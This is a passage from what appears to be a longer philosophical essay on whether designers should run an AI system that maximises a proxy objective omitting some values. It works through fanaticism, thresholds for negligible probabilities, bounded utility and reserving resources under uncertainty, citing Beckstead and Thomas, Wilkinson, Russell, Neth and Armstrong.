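In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then to swap that one for a ticket that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

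A theory of how to value such tickets must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory, which is almost the same as a fanatical one, ranks the last ticket above the first. On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find all three hard to accept.

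The chain also works for harms. Suppose someone faces a certain year of suffering and is offered a series of trades, each of which makes the suffering ten times longer but 0.1 per cent less likely. Every trade looks terrible. If each one does make the person's prospects worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then after 50,000 trades, a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of 10^50,000 years of suffering is worse than a certain year of it. To avoid this conclusion, a timid person has to accept at least one of the trades, risking ten times as much suffering for a slightly lower chance of it. Beckstead and Thomas consider timidity about harms especially implausible, because additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad.

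This argument does not establish enough to support the expected-loss argument. Fanaticism implies only that an unlikely loss can outweigh a guaranteed gain if the loss is large enough, not how large it must be. If each trade makes the harm ten times larger and lowers its probability by 0.1 per cent, the probability takes about 13,800 trades to fall to one in a million, and by then the harm is 10^13,800 times its original size. The reciprocal loss of 250,000 is only a million times the gain of 0.25, so tenfold increases would connect the two in six steps, each of which would cut the probability to a tenth. It is far from obvious that a harm ten times as large and a tenth as likely is worse. The break-even credence of one in a million comes from expected utility, which treats each of those six trades as exactly even.

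Designers can still be fanatical in principle even if they give the reciprocal hypothesis very little credence. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who maximises expected utility but is unsure which theory of value is right, where each theory also ranks options by expected utility. If this person prefers one option to another whenever every theory ranks it higher, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that their utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with positive weights. If a certain kind of loss is bad under every theory, and can be arbitrarily bad under one of them, it can be arbitrarily bad under the weighted sum too. This holds for any positive weights, so it does not require a common scale. Under My Favourite Theory, designers avoid this result by following only the most credible theory.

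### Scale and distant events

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a dilemma over Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose a person accepts this principle but is not fanatical about losses. For some probability, there is a sacrifice they would never make to remove that chance of a harm, however large the harm. By Scale Independence, they would not make any smaller sacrifice either, so they would refuse to suffer even a scratch to remove that chance of any catastrophe. At higher probabilities, they would make large sacrifices if the harm were large enough. Somewhere in between, a minute change in probability must therefore move them from refusing even a scratch to accepting large sacrifices.

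They can avoid this sharp boundary by giving up Scale Independence. They might then accept one certain death to avoid an even chance of three deaths, but not a million certain deaths to avoid an even chance of three million. A limit on how bad things can get has this effect, because three million deaths may then be less than twice as bad as one million.

Distant events cause another difficulty. Suppose there is an even chance that a thousand people will die in a remote galaxy, whatever anyone here does. One option here would kill a quadrillion more people if those deaths occur. Another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing a thousand people, and only if the distant deaths do not occur. The second option is clearly better. But if we count the distant deaths too, the first option gives an even chance of slightly more than a quadrillion deaths, and the second gives a very slightly higher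 chance of a thousand. Beckstead and Thomas show that a timid theory must deny, in some case of this form, that the second option is better, because the theory treats the slight rise in probability as decisive. The right choice here would depend on events in a galaxy that nobody here can affect. Wilkinson makes a similar argument about events in ancient Egypt.

Russell does not find the argument from distant events persuasive. The argument relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that Separability conflicts with Stochastic Dominance, a principle that few decision theorists dispute. Under Stochastic Dominance, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

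To see the conflict, suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if the first flip lands heads, 4 if it takes two flips, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one life fewer in each outcome, so W is better than either. By Separability, W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But a second coin can link the lotteries as follows, where w is the number of lives that W creates.

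| Lottery | Second coin heads | Second coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

X and Y each still have the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. The pair cannot be both worse than two copies of W and equal to them.

This contradiction arises only with lotteries that have infinitely many possible outcomes. Russell grants that a restricted version of Separability, with stronger supporting assumptions, can still support an argument for fanaticism. A restricted version could cover designers weighing a few hypotheses with finite losses. But the rationale for Separability was that distant events are irrelevant. That rationale doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, so anyone who restricts the principle needs a further reason to trust the restricted version.

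Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism will sometimes fail to rank options the way they already know they would after learning more. According to Russell, this argument has the same weakness, because the general principle behind it is also inconsistent with fanaticism.

### Small changes in probability

Many real choices slightly change a probability that is already substantial, as when a vote raises a candidate's chance of winning. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people who dislike fanaticism should object to letting such small changes decide a choice, just as they object to letting small probabilities decide one. But nobody can follow that objection consistently without giving up a very plausible principle.

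Suppose someone holds that saving a life for certain always matters more than a one-in-a-million chance of changing what happens, however large the change. Their plan's outcome depends on a wheel with a million equally likely numbers. They can adjust the plan so that it saves one more life whatever number comes up, but loses a million lives if the number is 1. By their own standard, this is an improvement, and so is the same adjustment for each of the other numbers in turn. After all million adjustments, the plan saves a million more lives and loses a million more under every number, so its outcomes are no better than before, even though the person judged every adjustment to be an improvement.

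Tarsney gives a general proof that such a view is incompatible with three principles: that preferences do not run in a circle, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that for any outcome there could be a better one and a worse one. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) nonetheless defends an intermediate view, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. On that view, it may be permissible for some designers to leave a system off because of a one-in-a-million credence in a huge loss, but others could reasonably run it.

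### Gambles worse than all their outcomes

Fanaticism also leads to paradoxes. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory implies that some gambles are better than every one of their possible outcomes, unless it violates an even more basic principle. The equivalent for losses is a gamble that is worse than every one of its possible outcomes.

The quantiliser leaves y at a random level between 0 and 0.1, and its expected loss under the reciprocal hypothesis is infinite. Every positive level of y gives a finite loss, so whatever level came up, designers would refuse to exchange it for a fresh draw. Yet before the first draw they have no reason to prefer it to the second, since the two gambles are identical. This breaks the rule that an option is better than a gamble if every possible outcome of the option is better than that gamble. Setting a floor on y above zero removes the paradox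 by making the expected loss finite.

Reckless theories also lead to an obsession with infinity. If a large enough finite loss can outweigh a smaller loss that is certain, however unlikely the large loss is, then an infinite loss can too. This problem affects even the logarithmic hypothesis. Its break-even credence of 3.9 per cent assumes that the system leaves one millionth of a unit of y, but some goods can disappear completely, as a species does when its last member dies. If y reaches exactly zero, the logarithmic loss is infinite, and any credence above zero in the hypothesis is enough to rule out running the system. But leaving it off also carries some chance of complete loss, so the decision would depend only on which option makes complete loss less likely, regardless of ordinary gains.

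Some philosophers think that neither side's paradoxes should worry people with moderate views. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some arguments for fanaticism cause trouble only for less plausible versions of moderation, while others raise problems that fanatics also face.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A simple alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it.

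Smith argues that real people cannot assign perfectly precise probabilities, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes of probability zero must also let them ignore outcomes whose probability is within some margin of error of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, and so would the next one, until people could ignore everything. Smith's preferred version would not help the designers anyway, because when there are only finitely many outcomes, its threshold can be lower than the probability of the least likely one, which would leave nothing to ignore.

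Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over many repeated gambles, but people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-million gamble. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, so good and bad luck can average out across all of them. This answer is weaker for omitted values. If a million design teams each took an independent one-in-a-million risk, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one loss. But whether a particular value is essential is a single fact about people. If it is essential, every team that depletes it is wrong at once, so having more teams does not average out the uncertainty.

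Designers who use a threshold must also decide what to apply it to. Beckstead and Thomas point out that one can divide a likely outcome into many slightly different ones, each below the threshold. Designers would face this problem whenever an objective omits many values. Suppose it omits 100, and each has an independent one in 100,000 chance of being essential with a very steep loss. With a threshold of one in 10,000, designers who consider the values separately would ignore them all. But the chance that at least one is essential in this way is about one in 1,000, which is above the threshold.

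Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, tail discounting, which sets aside the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes and uses them only to break ties. It does not depend on how finely one divides the outcomes, but it still treats probabilities just above and just below the threshold very differently. It would also let some tiny risks decide. Suppose designers set aside the worst 0.01 per cent of outcomes, and something else already has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster as bad as losing the omitted value. If a system raises the chance of such a disaster by one in a million, that increase falls well outside the worst 0.01 per cent, so the designers have to count it in full.

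Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, studies another objection, based on money pumps. A money pump is a series of choices that leaves someone worse off than they needed to be, whatever happens. Kosonen considers the Independence Money Pump a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities, because a risk can be below their threshold at first but above it once some event has happened.

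Suppose designers ignore probabilities below one in 100,000, a figure that Beckstead and Thomas use as an illustration. Their credence in the reciprocal hypothesis is one in a million. Before they switch the system on, a study will report that has a 1 per cent chance of raising that credence to one in 10,000 and will otherwise reduce it to zero. Today the designers want to run the system whatever the study finds, because they ignore the risk and holding back after a worrying result would forgo 1 per cent of the expected gain. But they know that after such a result they would stop ignoring the risk and leave the system off. They would therefore give up a small amount now to disable their own off switch, even though they could carry out the same plan without giving up anything if they stuck to it.

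One way to avoid this problem is to keep to the original plan even after the worrying result. The designers would then be running the system despite a risk that, under their own rule, they can no longer ignore.

### Opposite possibilities

Remote possibilities may also cancel out. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) discuss a stranger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomical number of happy days in return. However unlikely the stranger is to deliver, a large enough promise seems to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. Hiller and Hasan reply that someone else might, just as improbably, reward Pascal for keeping it. The stranger's offer seems persuasive because it draws attention to only one of these possibilities.

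A cautious designer could be making the same mistake. Leaving a system off might sacrifice an essential value that the proxy would have served. For example, a system told to improve public health might neglect privacy, but without it an epidemic might destroy something that no amount of privacy could replace. Let q be the credence that leaving the system off leads to a loss as large as L. Running the system is then better on average if

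(1 − p)G − pL > −qL

When q is zero, this gives the original break-even credence. For the logarithmic hypothesis, a q of 2 per cent raises the threshold for p from 3.9 to 5.8 per cent. When L is very large compared with G, the condition is roughly that p exceeds q by less than G/L, so the decision depends on the difference between the two credences.

Hiller and Hasan think that some small risks are not offset by equally likely benefits. Driving a car, for example, slightly increases the risk of climate damage, with no equally likely benefit to the climate. The risk to omitted values is often similarly lopsided, because maximising the proxy tends to deplete them and leaving the system off usually does not. The balance changes when a good is already running out without the system and the proxy covers that good.

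When the losses are very large, the two credences cancel only if they are almost equal. Under the reciprocal hypothesis, if p is two in 10,000 and q is one in 10,000, the difference is still a hundred times what is needed to keep the system off. But designers can rarely estimate such small credences accurately enough to know which is larger. If their only basis for a credence of a few in a million is that they cannot rule the hypothesis out, they usually cannot rule out its opposite either, so Hiller and Hasan's reply is convincing in that case. At a credence of 4 or 20 per cent, designers presumably have some positive evidence that the value is essential, and only comparable evidence for the opposite hypothesis would cancel it.

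### Which versions are fanatical?

Published thresholds for negligible probabilities vary widely. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. His contemporary Condorcet suggested one in 144,768. Monton's figure is about one in two quadrillion. The table shows whether someone using Buffon's or Monton's threshold would ignore a credence just above break-even.

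| Hypothesis and final level of y | Break-even credence | Ignored by Buffon? | Ignored by Monton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root, one millionth | 20% | No | No |
| Logarithmic, one millionth | 3.9% | No | No |
| Reciprocal, 0.01 | 1% | No | No |
| Reciprocal, one millionth | One in a million | Yes | No |
| Reciprocal, 10⁻¹⁶ | One in 10¹⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Logarithmic or reciprocal, exactly zero | Anything above zero | Yes | Yes |

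The charge of fanaticism therefore does not apply to the first three versions. A 20 per cent chance is higher than the chance of rolling a six, and even 3.9 per cent is hundreds of times Buffon's threshold. People sometimes treat risks of this size as zero. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss, but regards this as clearly foolish. The charge also does not apply to the logarithmic version as long as some of the omitted good remains, because the loss in that version grows so slowly.

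Under the reciprocal hypothesis, whether the charge of fanaticism applies depends on the designers' actual credence. If it is 1 per cent, they are not relying on a tiny probability, even though one in a million would have been enough. Critics can argue that 1 per cent is too high, but that is a dispute about the evidence. If the credence is only a few in a million, the charge applies in full. The case for leaving the system off then holds only if designers accept negative fanaticism, or at least count probabilities that Buffon and Condorcet would ignore, and if leaving it off carries no equally likely loss. Wilkinson, and Beckstead and Thomas, show that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but not that designers must leave the system off in such a case.

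Designers who can reliably stop the system may be able to avoid most of this dispute. If they stop it when y reaches one ten-thousandth of a unit, they lose only about 0.02 per cent of the gain, and the break-even credence for the reciprocal hypothesis rises to one in 10,000. At any credence below that, both someone who maximises expected utility and someone who ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold would run the system.

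## Does a limit on how bad things can get remove the problem?

Under the reciprocal hypothesis, the loss keeps growing as long as the omitted good keeps shrinking. Many decision theorists would reject the hypothesis because they hold that utility is bounded, so there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. If they are right, the loss eventually stops growing, and a tiny credence cannot always be decisive.

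The table shows the effect of such a limit in the two-good example. Maximising the proxy there leaves one millionth of a unit of y, and gains 0.25 if the goods are substitutes. The limit is the largest possible loss, measured from the status quo. The last column gives the level of y at which the reciprocal loss reaches the limit.

| Largest possible loss | Break-even credence | Level of y at the limit |
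|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.025% | 0.00025 |
| No limit | 0.0001% | – |

Designers with a credence of 1 per cent in the reciprocal hypothesis would run the system if the limit is 10 and leave it off if the limit is 100. So even when the loss is limited, the decision still depends on how large the worst possible loss is relative to the gain. A limit of 10 is 40 times the gain of 0.25, and anyone who accepts that limit must also accept a 2 per cent risk of the worst possible outcome in return for that gain.

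A limit also makes stopping the system early less urgent. With a credence of 1 per cent and no limit, running the system fully has an expected loss of about 2,500. With a limit of 10, it has an expected gain of 0.15, and stopping when y reaches 0.07 raises the gain only to 0.18.

### Gambles without a fair price

The main arguments for bounded utility concern gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the standard gamble, which is lottery W from Russell's argument with dollars in place of happy lives. The player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite.

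Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how this can lead a person to waste money. Lin values every dollar equally, however many she has, and owns a ticket for the game. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket to a second game, played with a separate coin, in exchange for hers. Lin spends $50 on the trip to make the swap. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so she could have saved the $50 by staying at home. Foreseeing the problem may not help her. In a variant where the stranger comes to her and would first reveal what her own ticket has paid, she pays $50 to avoid the meeting.

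Lin's preferences break a rule that Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this rule, someone who would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question must also prefer it before learning the answer, even if the list of possible answers is infinite. The statistician Leonard Savage's version, which covers only finite lists, is a central part of standard decision theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for Savage's version apply just as well to theirs. People who break either version sometimes pay to avoid free information, or reject the advice of a friend who shares their values and knows more.

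This argument helps designers less than it seems to, because it requires only that losses have some limit, and a limit of a trillion works as well as a limit of 10. If y cannot fall below one millionth, the reciprocal loss can never exceed 250,000. The gambles that trouble Lin then cannot arise, but the break-even credence is still one in a million.

The argument is also compatible with infinite differences in value. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, who prefers any chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. No ordinary bounded utility function can represent her preferences, but they satisfy the principle. The principle rules out an endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good, or twice as bad, as the one before. Someone could therefore satisfy it and still give freedom absolute priority over everything the proxy covers. If designers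 match the hypotheses on ordinary goods, the break-even credence for such a value is zero.

Russell and Isaacs are unsure what to conclude. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who points out that if utility is bounded, a thousand years of utter happiness starting at some distant date must be worth less than a Snickers bar today. They also discuss a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it added enough years. His preferences seem reasonable, but they require unbounded utility.

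### What Savage's axioms imply

Savage's theory provides another argument for a limit. In 1954, Savage showed that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person acts as if maximising expected utility, with both the probabilities and the utilities derived from the preferences. Wakker (1993) recounts in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* that Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered that the axioms also imply that utility is bounded.

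Wakker treats this as a fault in Savage's axioms. They require a person to rank every act against every other, including acts whose expected utility is infinite, and Wakker knows of no sensible way to rank those. Relaxing this one requirement allows unbounded utility and keeps the rest of Savage's theory. *Utility need not be bounded*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also attributes the problem to how the axioms handle infinite games, and revises them to allow both bounded and unbounded utility functions.

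People who want to rank every conceivable gamble must therefore accept bounded utility. Designers need to compare only a few options, all of which have finite expected utility if y has a floor. For them, Savage's result is a weaker reason to believe in a limit than Russell and Isaacs's arguments are.

### A limit on value or on the function used for decisions

Beckstead and Thomas distinguish a limit on value itself from a limit on only the function that guides choices. If value itself has a lower limit, a billion years of suffering may be barely worse than a million. If only the function that guides choices has one, a billion years may be a thousand times as bad as a million, but a person choosing under uncertainty gives it little more weight.

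Suppose someone counts a loss of size L as

10L/(10 + L)

Small losses then count almost in full, and no loss counts for more than 10. A loss of 100 counts as 9.1 and a loss of a billion as just under 10. Given a choice between losing 100 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of losing a billion, this person takes the gamble, because it counts as just under 9 and the certain loss counts as 9.1. If L measures how bad the outcomes really are, this person is extremely risk-seeking.

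Milder attitudes to risk do not provide a limit. Beckstead and Thomas consider a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which people adjust the weight they give to probabilities. Suppose designers replace the probability of the worse outcome with its square, so a 10 per cent chance counts as 1 per cent. The break-even credence for the reciprocal hypothesis rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, but it still approaches zero as the loss grows without limit.

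Some philosophers doubt that a limit on value differs from a limit on the decision function, because they think "how much worse" has no clear meaning apart from the risks it would be right to take. Forethought defines amounts of value through gambles in this way, and on that definition a bounded decision function is the same thing as bounded value. For those who accept the distinction, different evidence bears on each limit. A limit on value is a claim about what matters to people and may hold for only some goods, whereas a limit on the decision function is a claim about rational choice and applies to every hypothesis.

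### Life near the worst level

In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that any meaningful lower limit on value is implausible. They consider worlds already close to such a limit. Suppose the formula above measures the disvalue of bad things, such as lives full of suffering, and a world contains 990 units of them and nothing good. Its value is −9.9. The view's recommendation then depends on how it combines good and bad.

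If goods and bads count separately, adding a trillion more units of bad things lowers the world's value by less than 0.1, which would be worth accepting in exchange for a fifth of a unit of something good. If goods instead cancel bads before the formula applies, this trade is no longer attractive, but a desperate gamble is. An even chance of cancelling everything bad or adding a trillion more units has an expected value of about −5, which is much better than the current −9.9.

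A limit also causes trouble with ordinary coin tosses. Beckstead and Thomas give an example about happiness, adapted here to misery. One option brings 10¹⁰ years of misery on heads and an hour of happiness on tails. The other brings 10⁸⁰ years of misery on heads and an hour and one second of happiness on tails. If 10¹⁰ years of misery is already close enough to the worst possible level, the extra second of happiness makes the second option better.

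A limit can also make designers less careful because of harm unrelated to their system. If the world's losses have already reached 9 and the limit is 10, the system can add at most 1. With the gain still at 0.25, the break-even credence rises from 2.4 to 20 per cent. By this reasoning, designers should take greater risks with privacy, for example, merely because a famine elsewhere has already made the world very bad.

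A limit also does not prevent very unlikely possibilities from deciding choices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe an equally happy past but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the histories are true. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If value has an upper limit and the histories are true, the world is already so close to the limit that the first policy adds almost nothing. The second policy may therefore rank higher, although it will almost certainly help nobody.

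The best reply to Forethought is that these examples involve harms that someone can multiply without end, while the loss of one particular value may have a limit even if suffering has none. Once all music has vanished, for example, no more can be lost. Under the square-root hypothesis, the loss has such a limit. This reply is weaker for values that each person can enjoy or lack, such as freedom, because a system could create billions more people and deprive them of it too. It also does not refute the reciprocal hypothesis, on which the last traces of y become ever more valuable.

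Defenders of a limit could instead set it so high that no actual world comes near it. The absurd trades would then arise only in worlds far worse than any that people will face. But such a high limit does little for designers, because the limit on the loss has to be below about 2,500 to raise the break-even credence above Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000.

Nobody's intuitions about such worlds are very reliable. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which one group of people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another group would pay to save 2,000. They use it to question the feeling that tiny chances of enormous rewards are worth little. It is also a reason to be wary of the confident judgments about trillions of units of suffering that Forethought's argument relies on.

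### When the limit itself is uncertain

Given these arguments, designers can hardly be certain that a limit exists. Suppose they are 99 per cent confident that the reciprocal loss cannot exceed 10, and otherwise think it has no limit. The average loss under the hypothesis is then

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 250,000

or about 2,510. The break-even credence falls from 2.4 per cent to one in 10,000. Even a doubt of one in 25,000 about the limit is enough to double the average loss. Beckstead and Thomas's argument from Harsanyi's theorem has the same implication.

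Scaling down the losses in the unlimited version would reduce its influence, but that is harder to justify here than for rival accounts of human values. The limited and unlimited versions are identical for losses up to 10, so it is natural to measure both in the same unit, which leaves the unlimited losses at their full size.

An example from Forethought shows how much the choice of scale can matter when people are unsure about limits on value. It divides credence equally among three views: that value has no limits, that it has both an upper and a lower limit, and that it has only an upper limit. A cautious option gives a 90 per cent chance of a happy civilisation confined to the solar system, a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future. A bolder option gives a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and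 a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia.

If all three views place the same value on the difference between extinction and the best future, the cautious option scores much higher. This is because the third view has no lower limit and treats the dystopia as thousands of times worse than the best future is good, so it largely determines the average. Equalising the views' variance instead makes the options nearly equal. Forethought also tries comparing the views in pairs, using whatever each pair agrees on. The first and third views agree about bad things. Matching their scales there makes the best future enormously valuable on the first view, so the bold option scores higher.

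Doubt about an upper limit can thus favour taking risks, just as doubt about a lower limit favours caution. In the two-good example, scarce resources keep the gain at 0.25, so only doubt about the lower limit matters. A system that might create vast new resources would raise doubt about both limits. Forethought also mentions a reason to give unlimited views less influence. If representatives of different views could bargain in advance, those representing unlimited views would want most of their influence in worlds where extreme outcomes are possible, and might accept less influence in this one.

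A limit on the decision function would avoid much of this difficulty, because it applies even to hypotheses on which value has no limit. If nothing can count for more than 10, a loss of 250,000 counts for at most 10, whatever its source. But designers who adopt such a function must sometimes act against every hypothesis they believe. Even if they were certain that a loss of a billion is ten million times as bad as a loss of 100, they would still choose a 90 per cent chance of losing a billion over a certain loss of 100. They would also have to be certain that this is the right way to choose, which is hard to justify while the principle is in dispute.

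The other way to avoid the problem is to ignore the unlimited version as too improbable. Suppose designers give the reciprocal hypothesis a credence of 1 per cent, and are 99.5 per cent confident that a limit of 10 applies if it is true. Their credence in an unlimited loss is then one in 20,000, which Buffon would ignore. They would run the system if they counted only the limited version, but leave it off if they counted both versions and maximised expected utility. A small doubt about the limit therefore brings back both the problem and the dispute over fanaticism.

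### Harm without unlimited loss

An incomplete objective can cause harm even if there is a limit on how bad things can get. Neth reaches this conclusion by criticising the compactness condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use to prove that true utility can fall below any level. The condition fails for every utility function that has a worst level.

This is because the condition requires the set of feasible states whose value is at least a given level to be bounded. If that level is the worst possible one, the set contains every feasible state. Lowering an attribute only saves resources, so one can lower it forever without leaving the set.

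Neth considers the condition much too strict, and shows why by replacing true utility in the happiness and beauty example, x + y, with the S-shaped function

1/(1 + e^−(x + y))

which always lies between 0 and 1. The best state still has about 3.32 units of each attribute, and a system told to maximise happiness still drives beauty to zero. If the world begins with 3 units of each, utility falls from 0.998 to 0.986. The proxy still does harm, although the function violates the condition.

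In another respect the condition is too weak. The original function x + y satisfies it, yet maximising happiness slightly improves a world that starts with 2 units of each attribute, because the floor under beauty is too high for the theorem to guarantee harm. Neth also gives a case where the condition fails and no harm follows. Suppose x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The system can then replace each unit of x with a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising y also maximises true utility, wherever the floors are.

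Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that whenever true utility is at its feasible maximum, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy pushes all omitted attributes to their floors, so it cannot reach the best state. Neth supports the condition by comparing the attributes to parties bargaining over scarce resources. A reasonable settlement would leave something for the parties that the proxy does not represent.

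Minimal Balance can fail even where compactness holds. Suppose x is the omitted attribute, true utility is x + 2y, and a state is feasible if 2^(x+3) + 2^y is at most 20. Adding the first unit of x lowers the largest feasible y so much that the best state contains no x, so a system maximising y chooses the state people would want.

Minimal Balance concerns only the best attainable state, so it holds in the happiness and beauty example even if the world starts with 2 units of each attribute and gains from the proxy. Actual Balance, which guarantees a loss against the status quo, does not hold in that case. Actual Balance does hold if the world starts with 3 units of each, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

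Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that counts publications. At first the count may encourage useful work, even if the average paper becomes slightly less significant. Later, researchers publish many variations of the same paper. If today's papers have some significance, and no feasible number of insignificant ones would be as good, maximising the count must eventually leave the department worse off than it is now. The argument that such conditions hold widely is that today's world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and that people who cannot measure everything of value should hesitate to change it radically.

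Actual Balance requires only that the available resources cannot make up for losing the omitted value, so it can hold even when that value is not essential. It depends only on how utility ranks states, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Compressing utility into a limited range changes neither the ranking nor the best states, so a lower limit on utility does not fix the proxy when Actual Balance holds.

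For the same reason, neither condition determines how large the loss is. Suppose designers do not know whether the world has 2 or 3 units of each attribute. If true utility is x + y, maximising happiness gains 0.25 in the first case and loses 1.75 in the second, so it breaks even when their credence in the second case is 12 per cent. Under the S-shaped function, the break-even credence is 25 per cent, although both functions rank all states in the same order. Actual Balance guarantees only that the loss is above zero once the system has finished, and Neth's results do not cover how quickly utility falls before then. Designers who accept the condition still have to estimate the loss and compare it with the possible gain.

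## Does maximising expected utility already protect omitted values?

So far, the designers have weighed the gain against the loss to decide whether to run a system that maximises a fixed proxy. They could instead put their uncertainty into the system's objective. The system would assign a credence to each hypothesis about true utility and maximise the credence-weighted average of utility across them. If freedom is essential on one of the hypotheses, for example, the system would have a reason to preserve some freedom even without a rule requiring it.

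### The reserved share

Suppose that in the two-good example the system has a credence of 99 per cent in substitution, x + 0.5y, and 1 per cent in a hypothesis on which y is essential. Moving a little of the resources from x to y costs half that amount if the goods are substitutes. If y is essential, the move brings a benefit, which is largest when y is scarce. The system moves resources to y until the expected cost and benefit balance. Under the logarithmic hypothesis, a little more y is worth about 1/(2y) per unit when y is small, so the balance is

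0.01 × 1/(2y) = 0.99 × 0.5

This puts y at about 0.01, or 1 per cent of all resources. The table gives the result for four hypotheses, with scales matched at the status quo.

| Hypothesis with 1% credence | Share reserved for y | Gain given up if substitutes | Loss if essential, no reserve | Loss if essential, with reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root: 2√(xy) | 0.04% | 0.0002 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
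| Logarithmic: ½ ln x + ½ ln y | 1% | 0.005 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Reciprocal: −¼(1/x + 1/y) | 7% | 0.035 | 250,000 | 2.8 |
| Bounded reciprocal: 4xy/(x + y) | None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Protecting omitted values can require giving up only a small part of the possible gain. Under the reciprocal hypothesis, the reserve takes up 14 per cent of the possible gain of 0.25 and turns an expected loss of about 2,500 into an expected gain of 0.18. Almost all of the expected loss came from maximising the proxy as if there were no uncertainty. The reserve shrinks as the credence falls. At a credence of one in a million, the system sets aside 0.07 per cent of resources for y, which reduces the gain by about a seven-hundredth. Someone who thinks it fanatical to give up the whole gain for such a small credence might accept that reduction.

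If the loss has a limit, the system protects much less. Under the square-root hypothesis, it reserves so little that 96 per cent of the original utility is lost if y turns out to be essential. Under the bounded reciprocal, it reserves nothing until its credence reaches 11 per cent. Although y is essential there too, the first trace of it is worth only four times as much as a little more x was worth at the start, whereas the value of the first trace has no limit under the other three hypotheses. In these cases, the gamble is worth taking if the credences and the scale are right.

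### A thousand candidate values

Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* applies the same idea to many variables at once. People are known to care about five variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. Every variable starts at zero, and the agent has a budget of 1,000 units to invest. A variable grows roughly as the square root of the investment in it, so investing 200 units raises it to about 14. Between 1 and 99 of the 1,000 candidates are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach the same level.

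An agent that maximises the average of the five known variables invests 200 units in each and nothing in the rest. Armstrong then defines true utility as the average of all 105 variables that people care about, and has the agent maximise its expected value. The agent still favours the known variables, but it also invests in the candidates that are easy to increase, each of which has a one in ten chance of mattering, and leaves the stiff ones barely above zero. With exact square-root returns and 40 stiff variables, the known variables reach about 8.3 and the easily increased candidates about 0.83. The expected average over the 105 variables is then 1.15, compared with 0.67 for the agent that considers only the known five.

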